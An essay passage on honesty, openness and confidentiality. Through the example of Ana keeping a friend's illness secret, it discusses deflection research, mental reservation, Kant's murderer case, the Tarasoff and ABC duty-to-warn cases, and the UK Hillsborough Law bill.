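Participants had to choose between two imaginary people, so we can't tell from a figure like 89% how strongly anyone felt. Cait Lamberton, a consumer researcher who wasn't involved in the work, warned that employers may like you better for being straightforward and still not hire you.

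It is also unclear how far the findings apply to Ana, because the participants judged people who were hiding facts about themselves, while Ana is hiding a fact about Ben. Cara might resent it, or she might reflect that Ana would be just as discreet about her. Participants judged withholding harshly when it was a choice, so Cara would presumably judge Ana less harshly if she understood that Ana wasn't free to answer. The clearest way for Ana to explain this is to mention her promise to Ben, but that would protect her own reputation by giving Cara a strong hint about his health. A general rule about not discussing people's health is a weaker excuse, since Ana chose the rule, but it doesn't point to Ben.

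### Answering with another question

Ana could also reply to Cara's question with one of her own, such as "Are you worried about the project?" Bitterly and Schweitzer (2020) call this tactic deflection. In eight experiments, reported in *The economic and interpersonal consequences of deflecting direct questions*, they compared it with declining to answer, lying and telling the truth.

HKUST (2022), Bitterly's university, describes a design in which participants took the part of sellers with a painting to sell. They could ask a higher price if the buyer already owned another piece from the same collection. When they asked whether he did, a research assistant playing the buyer gave one of four scripted replies:

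| The buyer's reply | Price he paid | What sellers thought of him |
|---|---|---|
| Told the truth | Higher | They liked and trusted him |
| Declined to say | Lower than if he told the truth | They liked and trusted him less |
| Lied, and the seller later found out | Lower than if he deflected | They trusted him much less |
| Asked, "How much do you want for this piece?" | Lower than if he told the truth | They liked and trusted him more than if he declined |

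Bitterly and Schweitzer explain the difference by the motive listeners infer. Someone who declines to answer seems to be hiding something, while someone who replies with a question seems to be seeking information. Deflecting with a question sometimes worked better than answering honestly, for instance when the honest answer would have revealed past untrustworthy behavior. A joke can also deflect a question. Wharton Executive Education suggests that someone asked about their rent or salary might reply, "Will that impact who pays for coffee?"

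But deflection gives away less than a refusal only if the listener doesn't recognize it. If Ana asks about the project only when Ben is ill, and says "he's fine" when he is well, a listener who has noticed this pattern can learn as much from her question as from a refusal. Most listeners apparently don't notice, or don't pursue it. Bitterly told Knowledge at Wharton that most people whose question was deflected never returned to it, even when they stood to gain money by doing so.

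Changing the subject can backfire, though, if the change is too obvious. The Jury Expert (2011) describes an experiment in which a speaker asked about the War on Terror answered a question about healthcare instead. Listeners noticed, and judged him untrustworthy, dishonest and unlikable. They were much less likely to notice when his answer was closer to the question, perhaps because they were busy deciding whether they liked him and assumed he would answer what he was asked.

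Ana's question about the project is relevant enough to seem natural, since Cara is planning the project with Ben. Whether it would be honest depends on what Ana hopes Cara will conclude from it. It may also delay a refusal by only one turn, because Cara has a practical reason to find out about Ben. If she says, "Yes, I am worried, so is he well or not?", Ana will have to refuse after all, and Cara will already have seen her avoid the question once.

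## Keeping someone's secret without lying

When Ana agreed to keep Ben's illness private, she made a commitment to him, so on the working definition, keeping the secret is part of being trustworthy towards him. The same would be true of collecting him from hospital if she had promised to do that. But nobody is likely to question Ana about the lift, whereas Cara may well ask about Ben's health, and lying may be the easiest way to respond.

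### Three kinds of secret

The writer who gave up the nested picture had valued openness partly as a way of earning trust, and began to doubt this after sorting secrets by whom they concern and whom they could harm:

- *First-person secrets* are about me and could harm me. Ben's illness is one of these for Ben.
- *Second-person secrets* are things I know and you don't, which could hurt you, such as what I really think of your work.
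- *Third-person secrets* concern someone else, who also knows them and whom they could harm.

Sharing either of the first two kinds of secret encourages the other person to share in return. If I tell you about my debts, you may feel more comfortable telling me about yours, and if I tactfully tell you what I think of your work, you may do the same for me. Sharing third-person secrets has the opposite effect, because once Ben has told Ana about his illness, it becomes a third-person secret whenever she talks to Cara. So Ana shows Ben that his secrets would be safe with her by not telling him other people's. If she tells him about Greg's divorce, he has a good reason not to confide in her.

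People don't confide in someone who can't keep secrets. This is obvious once stated, but easy to overlook if you think that the more open you are, the more people should trust you.

Ben's evidence about Ana is rather one-sided, though. He finds out when she leaks a secret, but when she keeps one, he usually doesn't know it exists. He sees her discretion only when he knows there is something she could tell him, for example when he asks about Greg's divorce and she won't discuss it.

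A secret told in confidence may also affect the person it is kept from. Suppose Cara tells Ana in confidence that she may drop Ben from the project. If Ana tells Ben, she is being frank with him, but she is also showing him that she repeats what people tell her in confidence. He might be grateful for the warning and still decide to tell her less in future.

### Before anyone asks

Ana has more options before Ben confides in her than she will have when Cara asks. She can ask him who else knows, how long the matter has to stay private, and what he would like her to say if someone brings it up. She can also tell him that she won't tell anyone but won't lie about it either. She should mention any emergency in which she would tell someone anyway. Ben can then decide whether to confide in her on those terms, which he can't do if she waits until he has told her.

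The writer sometimes refused to keep secrets, even ones that people had shared by accident or had assumed, without saying so, would stay private. The writer later came to see this as honest and open but somewhat less trustworthy. Ana can fairly decline to hear a secret, but refusing to keep one she has already heard is much less fair.

Ana and Ben can also agree on something true for her to say. If Ben lets her tell Cara that he can't promise much for the next month, Cara learns what she most needs to know to plan the project. If she wonders why, she can ask Ben.

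### The onion test

Ana can also tell Cara in advance what sorts of things she keeps to herself. In *The Onion Test for Personal and Institutional Honesty* (2022), Messinger and Critch propose a test for doing this well. They picture a person or organization as an onion, with more private information in the inner layers. You pass the test if each layer "hides but does not mislead about" what is inside it. People who get to know you better may learn new things, but they shouldn't be shocked by the *types* of things you were hiding.

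They give four examples:

| What people hear at first | What they find out later | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I usually treat my health information as private" | The speaker has gout and diabetes | Pass |
| The same | The speaker runs a cocaine dealership | Fail |
| "Is it ok if I take notes on our conversation?" | The speaker mocked each point in a group chat with 12 people | Fail |
| The same, plus a warning that the speaker would like to share unfiltered thoughts with colleagues | The notes call someone overconfident | Pass |

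Critch, who came up with the model, thinks people and institutions tend to remove anything that might cause offence from their outer layers. Saying that you keep your health private corrects for this, because people then won't assume from your silence that you are well. He has used the model since 2008 and says he hasn't told a lie since. Messinger uses it more modestly, by asking what would shock people if they found out and how she can prevent the shock.

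The test is stricter than honesty in the working sense. If Cara has never wondered about Ben's health and Ana says nothing, Ana hasn't misled her, but Cara might still be shocked to learn how much Ana knew. Cara has less reason to be shocked if Ana has often said that she keeps other people's health news to herself. Even then, the remark about the gym would fail the test, because Ana would have used an outer layer to mislead Cara.

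Commenters raised several objections. One worried that the test depends too much on what people ought to expect. Messinger and Critch say that you needn't mention a mocking group chat if everyone has one, so someone who has misled another person could always reply that the other person should have known better. The test gives little help when people don't already agree about what is normal and right. Someone replied that they try harder to explain themselves to people whose expectations seem to differ from their own.

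Another commenter pointed out that a person who says "I keep my finances private" might be broke or very rich. If you keep paying for their dinner because you guess they are broke, you may be annoyed to learn that they are rich. That seems to be your own mistake, but the example shows that people can end up badly misinformed even when someone truthfully says they are keeping something private.

The most serious objection for Ana is that the existence of a secret is often secret too. If Alice asks what you are doing on her birthday, you can say you have plans you can't discuss, and she may enjoy the suspense. But Ben would be unhappy if Ana told Cara there were things about his health she couldn't discuss. Messinger herself suspects that refusing to confirm or deny something isn't always enough, and that someone who focuses too much on integrity may reveal that a secret exists, at least if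 they aren't very skilled.

### Five ways to answer Cara

Suppose Cara asks Ana whether Ben is well. Ana has roughly five options, apart from telling her:

| What Ana says | Honesty | Openness | What Ben might think | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Refusing:* "I leave people to share their own health news" | No cost, if it is true | Cara learns nothing about Ben, but knows that Ana is holding back | Ana kept her word, if she always says this | Cara takes it as bad news |
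| *Deflecting:* "Are you worried about the project?" | No cost, unless Ana wants Cara to infer that he is well | Cara learns nothing and may not notice | Ana kept her word, and skilfully | Cara asks again |
| *A partial truth:* "I saw him at the gym on Sunday" | Misleading, if she hopes Cara will take it as a yes | Cara learns something, but not what she asked | Ana kept her word by a trick | Cara asks, "So he's well?" |
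| *An ambiguous answer:* "There's nothing I can tell you" | Misleading, if she hopes Cara will think there is nothing to tell | Cara learns nothing | Ana kept her word, if Cara misunderstands | Cara understands |
| *A lie:* "He's fine" | Dishonest | Cara believes something false | Ana will go a long way for him, and can lie convincingly | Cara finds out |

Refusing to answer is the most open of these options in one respect, because Ana doesn't hide that she isn't answering. Cara knows that there may be more to learn and that Ben is the person to ask. If Ana manages to change the subject instead, Cara may like her better but may also forget to ask Ben.

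Partial truths needn't be misleading. Ana might say, "He's told me he's keen on the project, but you'd have to ask him about his health." This is honest and fairly helpful, but Ana is still refusing to discuss Ben's health. If she leaves out the second half so that Cara won't notice the gap, she is misleading her. So unless Cara happens to be satisfied by the part she hears, a partial truth can protect the secret better than a refusal only by being less honest. It also makes a later refusal more conspicuous. If Ana answers readily about the gym and then won't say whether Ben is well, Cara can tell exactly which question she is avoiding.

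### Mental reservation and the seal of confession

"There's nothing I can tell you" could mean that Ana has no news or that she isn't free to share it. Catholic theologians considered for several centuries whether an honest person may use such ambiguity. They held that one must never lie, even to save a life, but must also keep secrets faithfully. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Mental Reservation* (Slater, 1911), they developed the doctrine of mental reservation to satisfy both demands.

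Raymund of Pennafort proposed an early version, with some hesitation, in 1235. He considered how to answer murderers who ask whether the man they are hunting is in the house. He thought one should give no answer, and that if the silence betrays the man, the murderers are to blame for his death. But he also allowed an equivocal reply such as "He is not at home", which can mean "not at home to you". He even allowed people to say outright that the man isn't there, if their conscience tells them they should.

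Later writers applied the idea to priests, who must keep secret whatever people tell them in confession. A priest who is asked about a sin he has heard in confession should say "I do not know", meaning that he has no knowledge he can communicate. On the Catholic view this isn't a lie, because the priest's position gives his words a special sense. If the listener takes them in a false sense, he deceives himself, and the priest may permit this for a good reason.

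This excuse probably works better for the priest than for the person hiding someone from murderers. If everyone knows that priests say "I do not know" whether or not they have heard anything, the priest's reply amounts to a refusal to answer, and nobody who understands it ends up with a false belief. It also protects the secret, as a doctor's refusal does. "He is not at home" protects the man in the house only if the murderers misunderstand it. Someone who says it to save him is counting on the misunderstanding, not merely permitting it. That is misleading in the working sense, though it may well be justified.

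Ana is in a worse position than the priest, because not everyone knows that friends say "There's nothing I can tell you" to protect secrets. She has misled Cara if she chose the words because Cara would probably misunderstand them, but not if she would be content for Cara to take them either way.

In the sixteenth century some theologians went further. The canon lawyer Martin Aspilcueta, known as Navarrus, considered the case of Titius, who had privately said to a woman "I take thee for my wife" without intending to marry her. When a judge asked whether he had said those words, Titius denied it, silently adding that he hadn't said them *with the intention of marrying her*. Navarrus held that Titius had neither lied nor committed perjury, provided he had a good reason for answering as he did.

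This became known as strict mental reservation. In a wide reservation, a listener could in principle work out the other meaning from an ambiguity in the words or from the circumstances, but in a strict one the speaker adds it silently. The Jesuit Paul Laymann objected that strict reservations are lies, because the words are false and the speaker uses them to deceive. His objection seems right. If silent additions counted, Ana could tell Cara "He's fine", silently add "at arithmetic", and not be lying, and she could excuse any other false statement the same way. Pope Innocent XI condemned the strict doctrine in 1679, and according to the Catholic Encyclopedia no Catholic theologian has defended it since.

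Encyclopedia.com's *Mental Reservation* says that a speaker may use a wide mental reservation only for a reason grave enough to outweigh the evil of deceiving someone. It also rules out any reservation when the questioner, such as a judge asking legitimate questions or the other party to a contract, has a strict right to the truth.

Critics thought people would still abuse the doctrine. Protestants regarded it as a mere excuse for lying, according to *Doctrine of mental reservation*, and the philosopher Blaise Pascal, himself a Catholic, attacked the Jesuits for their moral laxity. The article *reservation mental* criticizes a case in J. P. Gury's 1864 casebook, in which an adulteress called Anna receives absolution and then equivocates to deny what she did. Anna is hiding her own secret from someone it affects, whereas the priest is hiding someone else's. The condition about good reasons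 is supposed to separate such cases, but the person with something to hide decides whether the reason is good.

### The murderer and the hiding place

Some people have kept such secrets by openly refusing to tell. Augustine's *On Lying* (c. 395) tells of a bishop, Firmus, who was hiding a man from the emperor's officers. Firmus told them that he could neither lie nor betray the man, and he held to this under torture. The emperor was so impressed that he pardoned the fugitive.

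Augustine saw that this is harder if the officers ask whether the man is in one particular place. An honest protector would say no if the man weren't there, so refusing to answer reveals that he is. Augustine advises saying, "I know where he is, but I will never show." If the protector says this wherever the man is hiding, the officers learn nothing about the place they named. But they do learn that the protector knows, and may torture him to find out. The answer wouldn't help Ana either, because the officers already knew that there was a fugitive, whereas Cara doesn't know that there is an illness.

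In 1797 the French writer Benjamin Constant attacked a "German philosopher" who held that it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether our friend is hiding in our house. Constant argued that we have a duty to tell the truth only to someone who has a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others. Kant accepted that he was the philosopher and defended the view in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797). People usually call this the case of the murderer at the door, although Timmermann points out in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'* (2025) that neither man mentions a door.

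Kant restricts the question to statements one can't avoid making, where the only possible answers are yes and no. Timmermann explains that the murderer forces the householder to choose between them by threatening to kill him too, which is why Kant doesn't consider silence. Kant then gives three main arguments:

1. The phrase "a right to the truth" makes no sense, because truth isn't a possession that we can grant to one person and refuse to another.
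2. The liar does no wrong to the murderer, who has no business forcing an answer, but he wrongs humanity in general. He does what he can to make people's statements lose credit, and all rights based on contracts depend on that credit.
3. The liar is responsible for whatever follows from the lie. If he says that his friend has gone out, and the friend really has slipped out and meets the murderer in the street, the liar is to blame for his death. If he had told the truth, neighbours might have caught the murderer while he searched the house.

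The third argument seems to apply equally to telling the truth, since the householder who says "yes" may also cause his friend's death. Kant replies that this harm is an accident, because a householder who must speak has no choice but to be truthful. But this assumes a duty to be truthful, which is the point in dispute. As for the argument about contracts, few people would refuse to sign a contract because they had heard that someone lied to a murderer. Timmermann calls this argument "woefully inadequate" and adds that the theologian Johann David Michaelis had already made it in 1750.

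Samuel Johnson's view is closer to what most of us think about trustworthiness. Timmermann's *Kant and the Supposed Right to Lie* quotes him as allowing a lie to the murderer "because you are under a previous obligation not to betray a man". Ana has a previous obligation too, but she can meet it without lying. Cara is not threatening violence, and Ana can decline to say yes or no, so even Kant would let her keep Ben's secret by refusing to answer. Under Constant's principle, Cara has no right to the truth about Ben's health if it would injure him, so Ana could lie without first trying to refuse. Allowing the lie to the murderer but not the lie to Cara therefore requires a narrower exception than Constant's.

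### Being honest about when one would lie

Yudkowsky used to follow a rule of never saying anything literally false. He came to doubt it as a general rule, partly because it favours people who can quickly think of something true to say, and partly because he would lie to Nazis about Jews in his attic. In *Meta-Honesty*, he proposes a replacement with two parts. You shouldn't lie when a normal, highly honest person wouldn't. And if someone asks when you would lie, you should give them an accurate picture, with no lies at all.

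He insists that a lie isn't acceptable just because you would admit it when asked. Before lying, you should be willing to defend the lie publicly, including to someone who had never heard of his code, as one that even an unusually honest person ought to tell. Ana's lie to Cara would probably fail this test. Yudkowsky reserves lies for cases where, for example, someone's life or freedom is at stake, and Ben's privacy seems closer to the secret date, which Yudkowsky would decline to discuss rather than lie about.

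People could easily misuse questions about when someone would lie. If Cara asks Ana on an ordinary day, "Would you lie to me to protect a friend's secret?", Ana can discuss it frankly. If Cara asks this just after asking about Ben, she may be trying to find out about his health indirectly. Yudkowsky thinks we should consistently decline questions that come too close to a particular fact, or answer them in more general terms, even when we have nothing to hide. He worries that this may be too subtle for most people, who might remember only that lying is sometimes all right.

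Kant says that a man who is asked whether he intends to tell the truth, and who first asks to consider possible exceptions, is already a liar "in potentia" (potentially). But nearly everyone would make some exception, and someone who admits this gives you a better idea of when to believe him than someone who takes offence at the question.

But being open about one's lies makes them less effective. Suppose, as before, that Cara thinks there is a 10% chance that Ben is ill. If she is certain that Ana never lies, her estimate falls to zero when Ana says "He's fine". If she thinks there is an even chance that Ana would lie to protect him, it falls only to about 5%. If she knows that Ana would lie, it stays at 10%, because Ana would say "He's fine" in either case. Ana's lie then protects Ben no better than a policy of always refusing to answer, and her true reports that people are fine are no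 longer evidence that they are. This is a small-scale version of Kant's worry about statements losing their credit. Yudkowsky accepts this consequence. He says that if he tells you he stayed at home last night, you have learned that he wasn't at the cinema, but you have no evidence that he wasn't hiding a fugitive.

### Whether a lie can show that someone is trustworthy

According to the writer who distinguishes three kinds of secrets, people sometimes have to lie to protect an important secret, so dishonesty can be a sign of trustworthiness. The writer also suggests that, because trustworthy people are often honest, such a lie might indirectly be a sign of general honesty, but admits that this is a bit of a stretch.

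The first claim is partly right. If Ben learns that Ana lied to Cara for his sake, he has good evidence that she takes his confidence seriously, since lying to a friend was probably unpleasant and risky for her. But he would have nearly the same evidence if she had refused to answer and put up with Cara's annoyance. The lie is stronger evidence only if a refusal would have revealed his secret.

It also shows him that she might lie to *him*. Augustine makes this argument against people who lie for good ends. He asks how we can believe someone who thinks lying is sometimes right, since that person may think it is right now. He sees only three possibilities: we don't believe good people, we believe people who we think are sometimes obliged to lie, or we deny that good people ever lie. He calls the first pernicious and the second foolish, so he concludes that good people never lie.

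We can reasonably trust someone who sometimes lies if we know roughly when they would lie. Suppose Ana lies only to protect confidences. Ben can still believe her about train times and restaurants, but he should be more careful about anything another person might have told her in confidence. If he asks whether Cara is happy with his work and Ana says, "She's delighted," he can't rely on her answer, because she would say the same if Cara had told her privately that she meant to drop him from the project. If Ana instead refused to answer questions like this but never lied, Ben might leave without an answer, but he could believe her when she did tell him that Cara was delighted.

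Even if Ana feels that a lie would be kinder to Cara than a refusal, the lie would help Ben and leave Cara planning a project around someone who may be too ill to work on it. *The surprising costs of silence*, whose abstract Yudkowsky quotes, covers a different kind of lie, one meant to help the person who hears it. It reports seven experiments with 3,883 participants. Speakers often thought it more ethical to leave something out than to tell such a lie, while the people on the receiving end often thought the opposite, because they cared more about whether the deception helped or harmed them.

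## Deciding whether a promise of secrecy must give way

Ana can keep Ben's illness from Cara without lying, for instance by declining to discuss it. But if Cara needs the information to avoid some harm, Ana has to choose between warning her and keeping her promise to Ben. She can't decide by asking which choice is honest, because she can be honest either way.

### What a promise of secrecy rests on

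The philosopher Sissela Bok, who discusses this choice in *Secrets* (1982), thinks there is a presumption against lying but no general presumption against secrecy. Lee (2011), in *Bok on Confidentiality*, divides the duty of confidentiality Bok describes into a negative duty not to disclose a secret and a positive duty to protect it. Ana would breach the positive duty if she left Ben's message open on her screen.

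Lee's *Four Arguments for Confidentiality* (2011) summarizes Bok's grounds for the duty:

1. People need control over personal information, to keep their privacy and guard against danger.
2. People may share their secrets as well as have them, because close relationships are valuable.
3. A pledge of silence creates an obligation, because whoever makes it gives up some of her freedom of action.
4. Professional confidentiality has extra weight because it is useful to individuals and to society.

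The fourth ground doesn't apply to Ana, who is only a friend. For professionals, it depends largely on what clients would do without confidentiality. Edwards's *Confidentiality and the Professions* lists seven values behind professional secrecy, including clients' willingness to seek help and speak openly. So patients are more open with a doctor who keeps what they tell her secret.

Bok thinks these grounds are strong but can't support secrecy that undermines the respect for persons and the human bonds that confidentiality is meant to protect. We can see why by considering each ground when a secret endangers someone else. Lee (2011), in *Bok*, quotes her as saying that control over secrecy protects our identity, plans, actions and property. That could include a plan to kill someone, but the intended victim has plans to protect too. Ben's friendship with Ana is valuable, but so is Cara's.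 And Ana can give up her own freedom to talk, but not Cara's claim to be warned.

Ben seems to have wanted a promise precisely because other people might have reasons to know. If Ana's promise gave way whenever someone had such a reason, it would be worth very little to him, so it seems that only a serious claim can override it.

Some professionals treat secrecy as nearly absolute. In the 1980s, model rules for American lawyers prohibited them from revealing most of the crimes their clients were planning. *Confidentiality in the Professions of Law, Medicine, Psychotherapy*, a dissertation that also covers Catholic confession, argues that the duty is strong in all these fields but can be outweighed. Bok (1983), in *The Limits of Confidentiality*, observes that a duty of confidentiality also helps newer occupations claim professional status, so a profession's insistence on secrecy is weak evidence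 that its clients need it.

### A patient who threatened to kill

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she returned from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but it was easy to tell that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to help confine Poddar. Officers picked him up, thought he seemed rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then asked the police to return Moore's letter to them, and told staff to destroy the copies and Moore's notes and to take no further action to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded her brother to share an apartment with him near her home, and on 27 October he killed her.

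This is what her parents alleged. A lower court had dismissed their case before trial, so the Supreme Court of California had to decide only whether such facts could support a claim. Tobriner (1976) wrote for the majority in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* that they could. Once a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect the foreseeable victim. Warning the victim is one way to meet this duty, which is often called a duty to warn, but telling the police or taking some other reasonable step may be enough in other cases.

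The common law traditionally did not require people to control someone else's conduct or to warn those he endangered. Courts made an exception for anyone with a special relationship to the dangerous person or to the victim, and Tobriner held that a therapist's relationship with a patient was enough. He compared the therapist to a doctor who diagnoses a contagious disease and fails to warn the patient's family. The relationship that obliges a therapist to keep a patient's secrets can therefore also oblige him to protect a stranger from that patient. Ana has no professional relationship with Ben, so under the traditional rule she probably wouldn't have a legal duty to warn Cara, whatever she ought to do morally.

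Tobriner accepted that therapy depends on confidentiality and that therapists shouldn't routinely report threats, few of which patients carry out. He allowed disclosure only where it is necessary to avert danger, writing that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." Even then, he said, the therapist should be discreet and protect the patient's privacy as far as possible.

The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies objected that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. Suppose 1,000 patients make threats and 10 of them would carry them out. If therapists correctly identify 8 of these 10 but also suspect 10% of the other 990, they will give 107 warnings, and 99 of these will be unnecessary. If half of the 8 correct warnings prevent an attack, four attacks will be prevented. Tobriner thought that saving lives justified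 unnecessary warnings, and that the harm a warning does to a patient is uncertain and much smaller than the harm of locking him up.

But Justice Clark, who dissented, argued that the new duty would increase violence by making treatment less effective. In this example, the rule would do more harm than good if more than four attacks happened because patients stayed away from therapy or hid their thoughts from their therapists. The majority opinion has no figures to settle this. Justice Mosk agreed that the parents could sue, because the therapists had allegedly predicted the killing, but he didn't think therapists should be liable for failing to predict violence.

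### A father who didn't want his daughter told

In 2007 a man in England killed his wife. He was mentally ill, and a court convicted him of manslaughter and sent him to a psychiatric hospital. In 2009 doctors confirmed that he had Huntington's disease, a progressive and fatal neurological condition. Each child of someone with the disease has a 50% chance of developing it. According to NHS Resolution's *Case of note*, those caring for him considered overriding his confidentiality and telling his daughters, but he refused consent. One daughter, whom the courts call ABC, was pregnant, and nobody told her about her risk during the pregnancy.

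ABC sued. As the case note *ABC v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust & Ors* (2020) explains, Mrs Justice Yip had to decide whether the hospitals had a duty to alert ABC in time for her to end the pregnancy. She held that the trust running the psychiatric hospital did have a duty to ABC, although ABC wasn't its patient in the way her father was. *ABC v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust and others*, another note on the case, describes this as a duty to balance ABC's interest in knowing her risk against her father's interest in confidentiality and the public's interest in medical confidentiality generally, and then to act on the result.

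MedicalBrief quotes Yip as saying that this was not "a free-standing duty of disclosure" and didn't extend to all relatives. It ran parallel to the duty doctors already had under their professional guidance. ABC still lost. UK Human Rights Blog's *Doctor/patient confidentiality in genetic disease case* (2020) reports that Yip found no breach of the duty, and that ABC hadn't shown that the failure to tell her caused the harm she claimed.

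A duty to balance interests is easier to meet than a duty to tell. Two hospitals could weigh the same facts carefully, reach different decisions, and both comply with the law. ABC could have complained if the trust had ignored her interests, but she wasn't entitled to have them prevail.

The cases also differ in what a disclosure could achieve. A warning might have kept Tarasoff alive, whereas telling ABC about her risk could only have given her a choice, because she had already inherited her genes. Her baby had a 25% chance of inheriting Huntington's disease. A test on ABC would have changed that figure to either zero or 50%, and she could then have decided what to do about the pregnancy. But some people at risk of Huntington's would rather not know, and staff could hardly have asked ABC whether she wanted to know without strongly hinting that she was at risk.

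### Five questions for a confidant

Neither judgment was about friends, but together with Bok's account they suggest what Ana should ask herself before she breaks a confidence:

1. *How grave is the harm, and how likely?* A 2% chance that someone will die is a better reason to speak than a 60% chance that a report will be late.
2. *Would telling prevent it?* Moore told the campus police about Poddar, and Tarasoff died anyway. Ana needs to tell someone who can do something about the danger, unless she can remove it without telling anyone.
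3. *Can I ask for consent?* Ben may agree, or prefer to tell Cara himself. Ana should skip this step only if there is no time or if asking would make the danger worse, as it might have done with Poddar.
4. *How little can I say, and to how few people?* Cara may need to know that she is in danger without needing to know the diagnosis.
5. *What did I say about limits at the start?* Ana may have told Ben when she would speak up, or she may have promised him silence without mentioning any exceptions.

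In the harmless version of the example, Ben's illness makes him tired and he may finish his part of the project late. In the dangerous version, it causes sudden blackouts, and he plans to drive Cara to a meeting on Friday.

| Question | Harmless version | Dangerous version |
|---|---|---|
| How grave and likely is the harm? | A delay is likely but not grave | A crash is unlikely on any one trip, but could kill them both and other people |
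| Would telling prevent it? | Partly, since Cara could plan for a delay | Yes, if Cara refuses to let him drive |
| Can Ana ask for consent? | Yes, there is plenty of time | Yes, if she can reach him before Friday |
| How little can she say? | Nothing, or whatever Ben agrees to | "Please don't let Ben drive on Friday" |
| What if she mentioned no limits? | She should keep the secret | She should still prevent the trip, and tell Cara if she has to |

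In the harmless version, Ana should keep quiet and encourage Ben to promise less. In the dangerous version, she should first talk to Ben. She might say that she can't let Cara get into the car without knowing about his blackouts, and ask whether he will take the train or tell Cara himself. She could also offer to drive. If the chance of a serious crash is 2% and a warning would stop the trip nine times in ten, warning Cara reduces the risk to 0.2%. If Ana drives instead, she removes the risk from Ben's blackouts without Cara learning about them.

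That works for Friday but not for Ben's other journeys. If he won't stop driving, Ana may have to tell his doctor or the licensing authority, who can do something about it.

If Ana warns Cara, she can't control what Cara infers. Cara will probably guess that Ben is ill, or perhaps that he drinks. Ana should accept this if she has no other way to stop the trip, but she needn't confirm the guess.

Many cases lie between these two. Suppose Cara is about to put her savings into the project, expecting Ben to work on it for a year, and Ana knows he probably can't. Nobody will die, but the harm to Cara would be serious and hard to undo. Ana has time to press Ben to talk to Cara before she signs anything. If he refuses, Ana could advise Cara to get a written commitment from everyone involved, which would be good advice even if everyone were well. If Cara ignored it, I think Ana could reasonably say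 more, but it is a close call.

### Stating the limits in advance

If Ana told Ben, "I won't repeat this unless someone could get badly hurt," she keeps her word when she warns Cara about the blackouts. If she promised to tell no one and mentioned no exceptions, it is less clear whether the warning breaks her promise.

Tobriner would probably say that a doctor who gives a necessary warning doesn't break a promise. He held that such a warning is not a breach of trust, and pointed out that the American Medical Association's principles already let doctors reveal confidences to protect other people. On this view, confidentiality has a built-in exception, so the patient was never promised silence about a serious threat. Secrets between friends may carry a similar implied exception, since few of us would expect a friend to let someone die to spare us embarrassment.

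On Ross's view of promises, one could instead say that Ana breaks her promise and is right to do so. The difference affects what she owes Ben afterwards. If the exception was always part of the agreement, he has no complaint, though he may be upset. If she broke a promise for a good reason, she owes him an explanation and perhaps an apology. In either case, she should tell him what she did, because he needs to know who knows about his illness.

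If Ana tells Ben that she would act on some things he might tell her, he may leave out the blackouts, and then she can't help anyone. This is Clark's worry about therapists on a smaller scale. But if she knows he takes her promise as absolute, and keeps quiet about her exceptions so that he will go on believing this and talk freely, she is misleading him. So both honesty and trustworthiness give her a reason to tell him about the exceptions in advance.

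The limits also have to be clear enough for Ben to use. "I won't tell anyone unless I think it's important" hardly limits what Ana may do. Ben learns much more from "I'd speak up if someone could be seriously hurt, and I'd come to you first if I could."

### Telling as punishment

The five questions are all about preventing harm, but people often reveal secrets for other reasons. In *Morality, Punishment, and Revealing Other People's Secrets* (2022), the psychologists Jessica Salerno and Michael Slepian report nine studies of when people reveal secrets. Some used imagined scenarios, while others covered real leaks of private information by hackers, or thousands of secrets that participants had learned in everyday life and either kept or revealed.

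People were more likely to reveal a secret if it violated their own moral values. Salerno and Slepian attribute this to moral outrage, which made participants want to punish the person whose secret it was. The everyday evidence is correlational, and people may not do what they say they would do in a scenario, but both kinds of evidence showed the same pattern.

Suppose Ben also tells Ana that he cheated on a former partner years ago. She is furious and feels that people ought to know. Telling Cara wouldn't prevent anything, so on the five questions Ana has no reason to do it. Her anger could also make her overestimate how dangerous Ben is when she answers those questions, or say more than a warning requires. She can check for this by imagining that the same danger came from something blameless, such as blackouts, and asking whether she would still tell the same people the same things.

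### Codes for public officials

Official codes also treat honesty and openness as separate duties. The UK's seven principles of public life, which apply to everyone who holds public office there, list each one separately. Honesty requires officials to be truthful, while openness requires them to make decisions transparently and not to withhold information from the public without clear and lawful reasons. An official who admits to withholding a document, but has no good reason to withhold it, has therefore been honest but not open.

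Robert Francis drew finer distinctions in his 2013 report on the Mid Staffordshire hospital scandal, in which poor care had harmed many patients. He defined three terms:

- *Openness* means letting people raise concerns without fear and answering their questions.
- *Transparency* means sharing true information about performance and outcomes with staff, patients, the public and regulators.
- *Candour* means telling patients that treatment has harmed them, and offering a remedy, whether or not they have complained or asked.

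Francis's openness is narrower than the working sense, since it mostly concerns questions people have asked. His candour is closer in one respect, because it includes volunteering information, but it applies only to harm and is owed to the patient. A doctor who tells a patient about a mistake in that patient's treatment breaks nobody's confidence.

The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, or Hillsborough Law, would impose a broader duty of candour on British officials. It is named after the 1989 stadium disaster that killed 97 Liverpool football supporters. An independent inquiry later found that the police had covered up their own mistakes and blamed the supporters (Lawless, 2026, *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*).

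According to Major's *Hillsborough Law update*, the Commons passed the bill in July 2026 and the Lords gave it a second reading on 1 September. UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (2026), updated on 26 November, shows that the bill is not yet law and is still in the Lords, with a current text dated 21 October.

The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describe the bill as it left the Commons. Officials with relevant information would have to notify an inquiry without waiting to be asked. If directed to help, they would also have to point out especially significant information and correct any errors or omissions. Failing to do so in order to impede the inquiry would be a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison. Misleading the public would be a separate offence, so an official could break the duty of candour without deceiving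 anyone.

Secret information caused the most trouble. Public Law Project's *The Hillsborough Law* (2026) reports that the government delayed the bill in January amid concern about an amendment on the security services' cooperation. After pressure from bereaved families, ministers agreed that the duty would cover the services, but under a special procedure. An intelligence officer with relevant secrets would give them to the head of the service rather than to the inquiry, and the head would have to pass them on. If another department held secrets that came from the service, it would tell the service, which would notify the inquiry.

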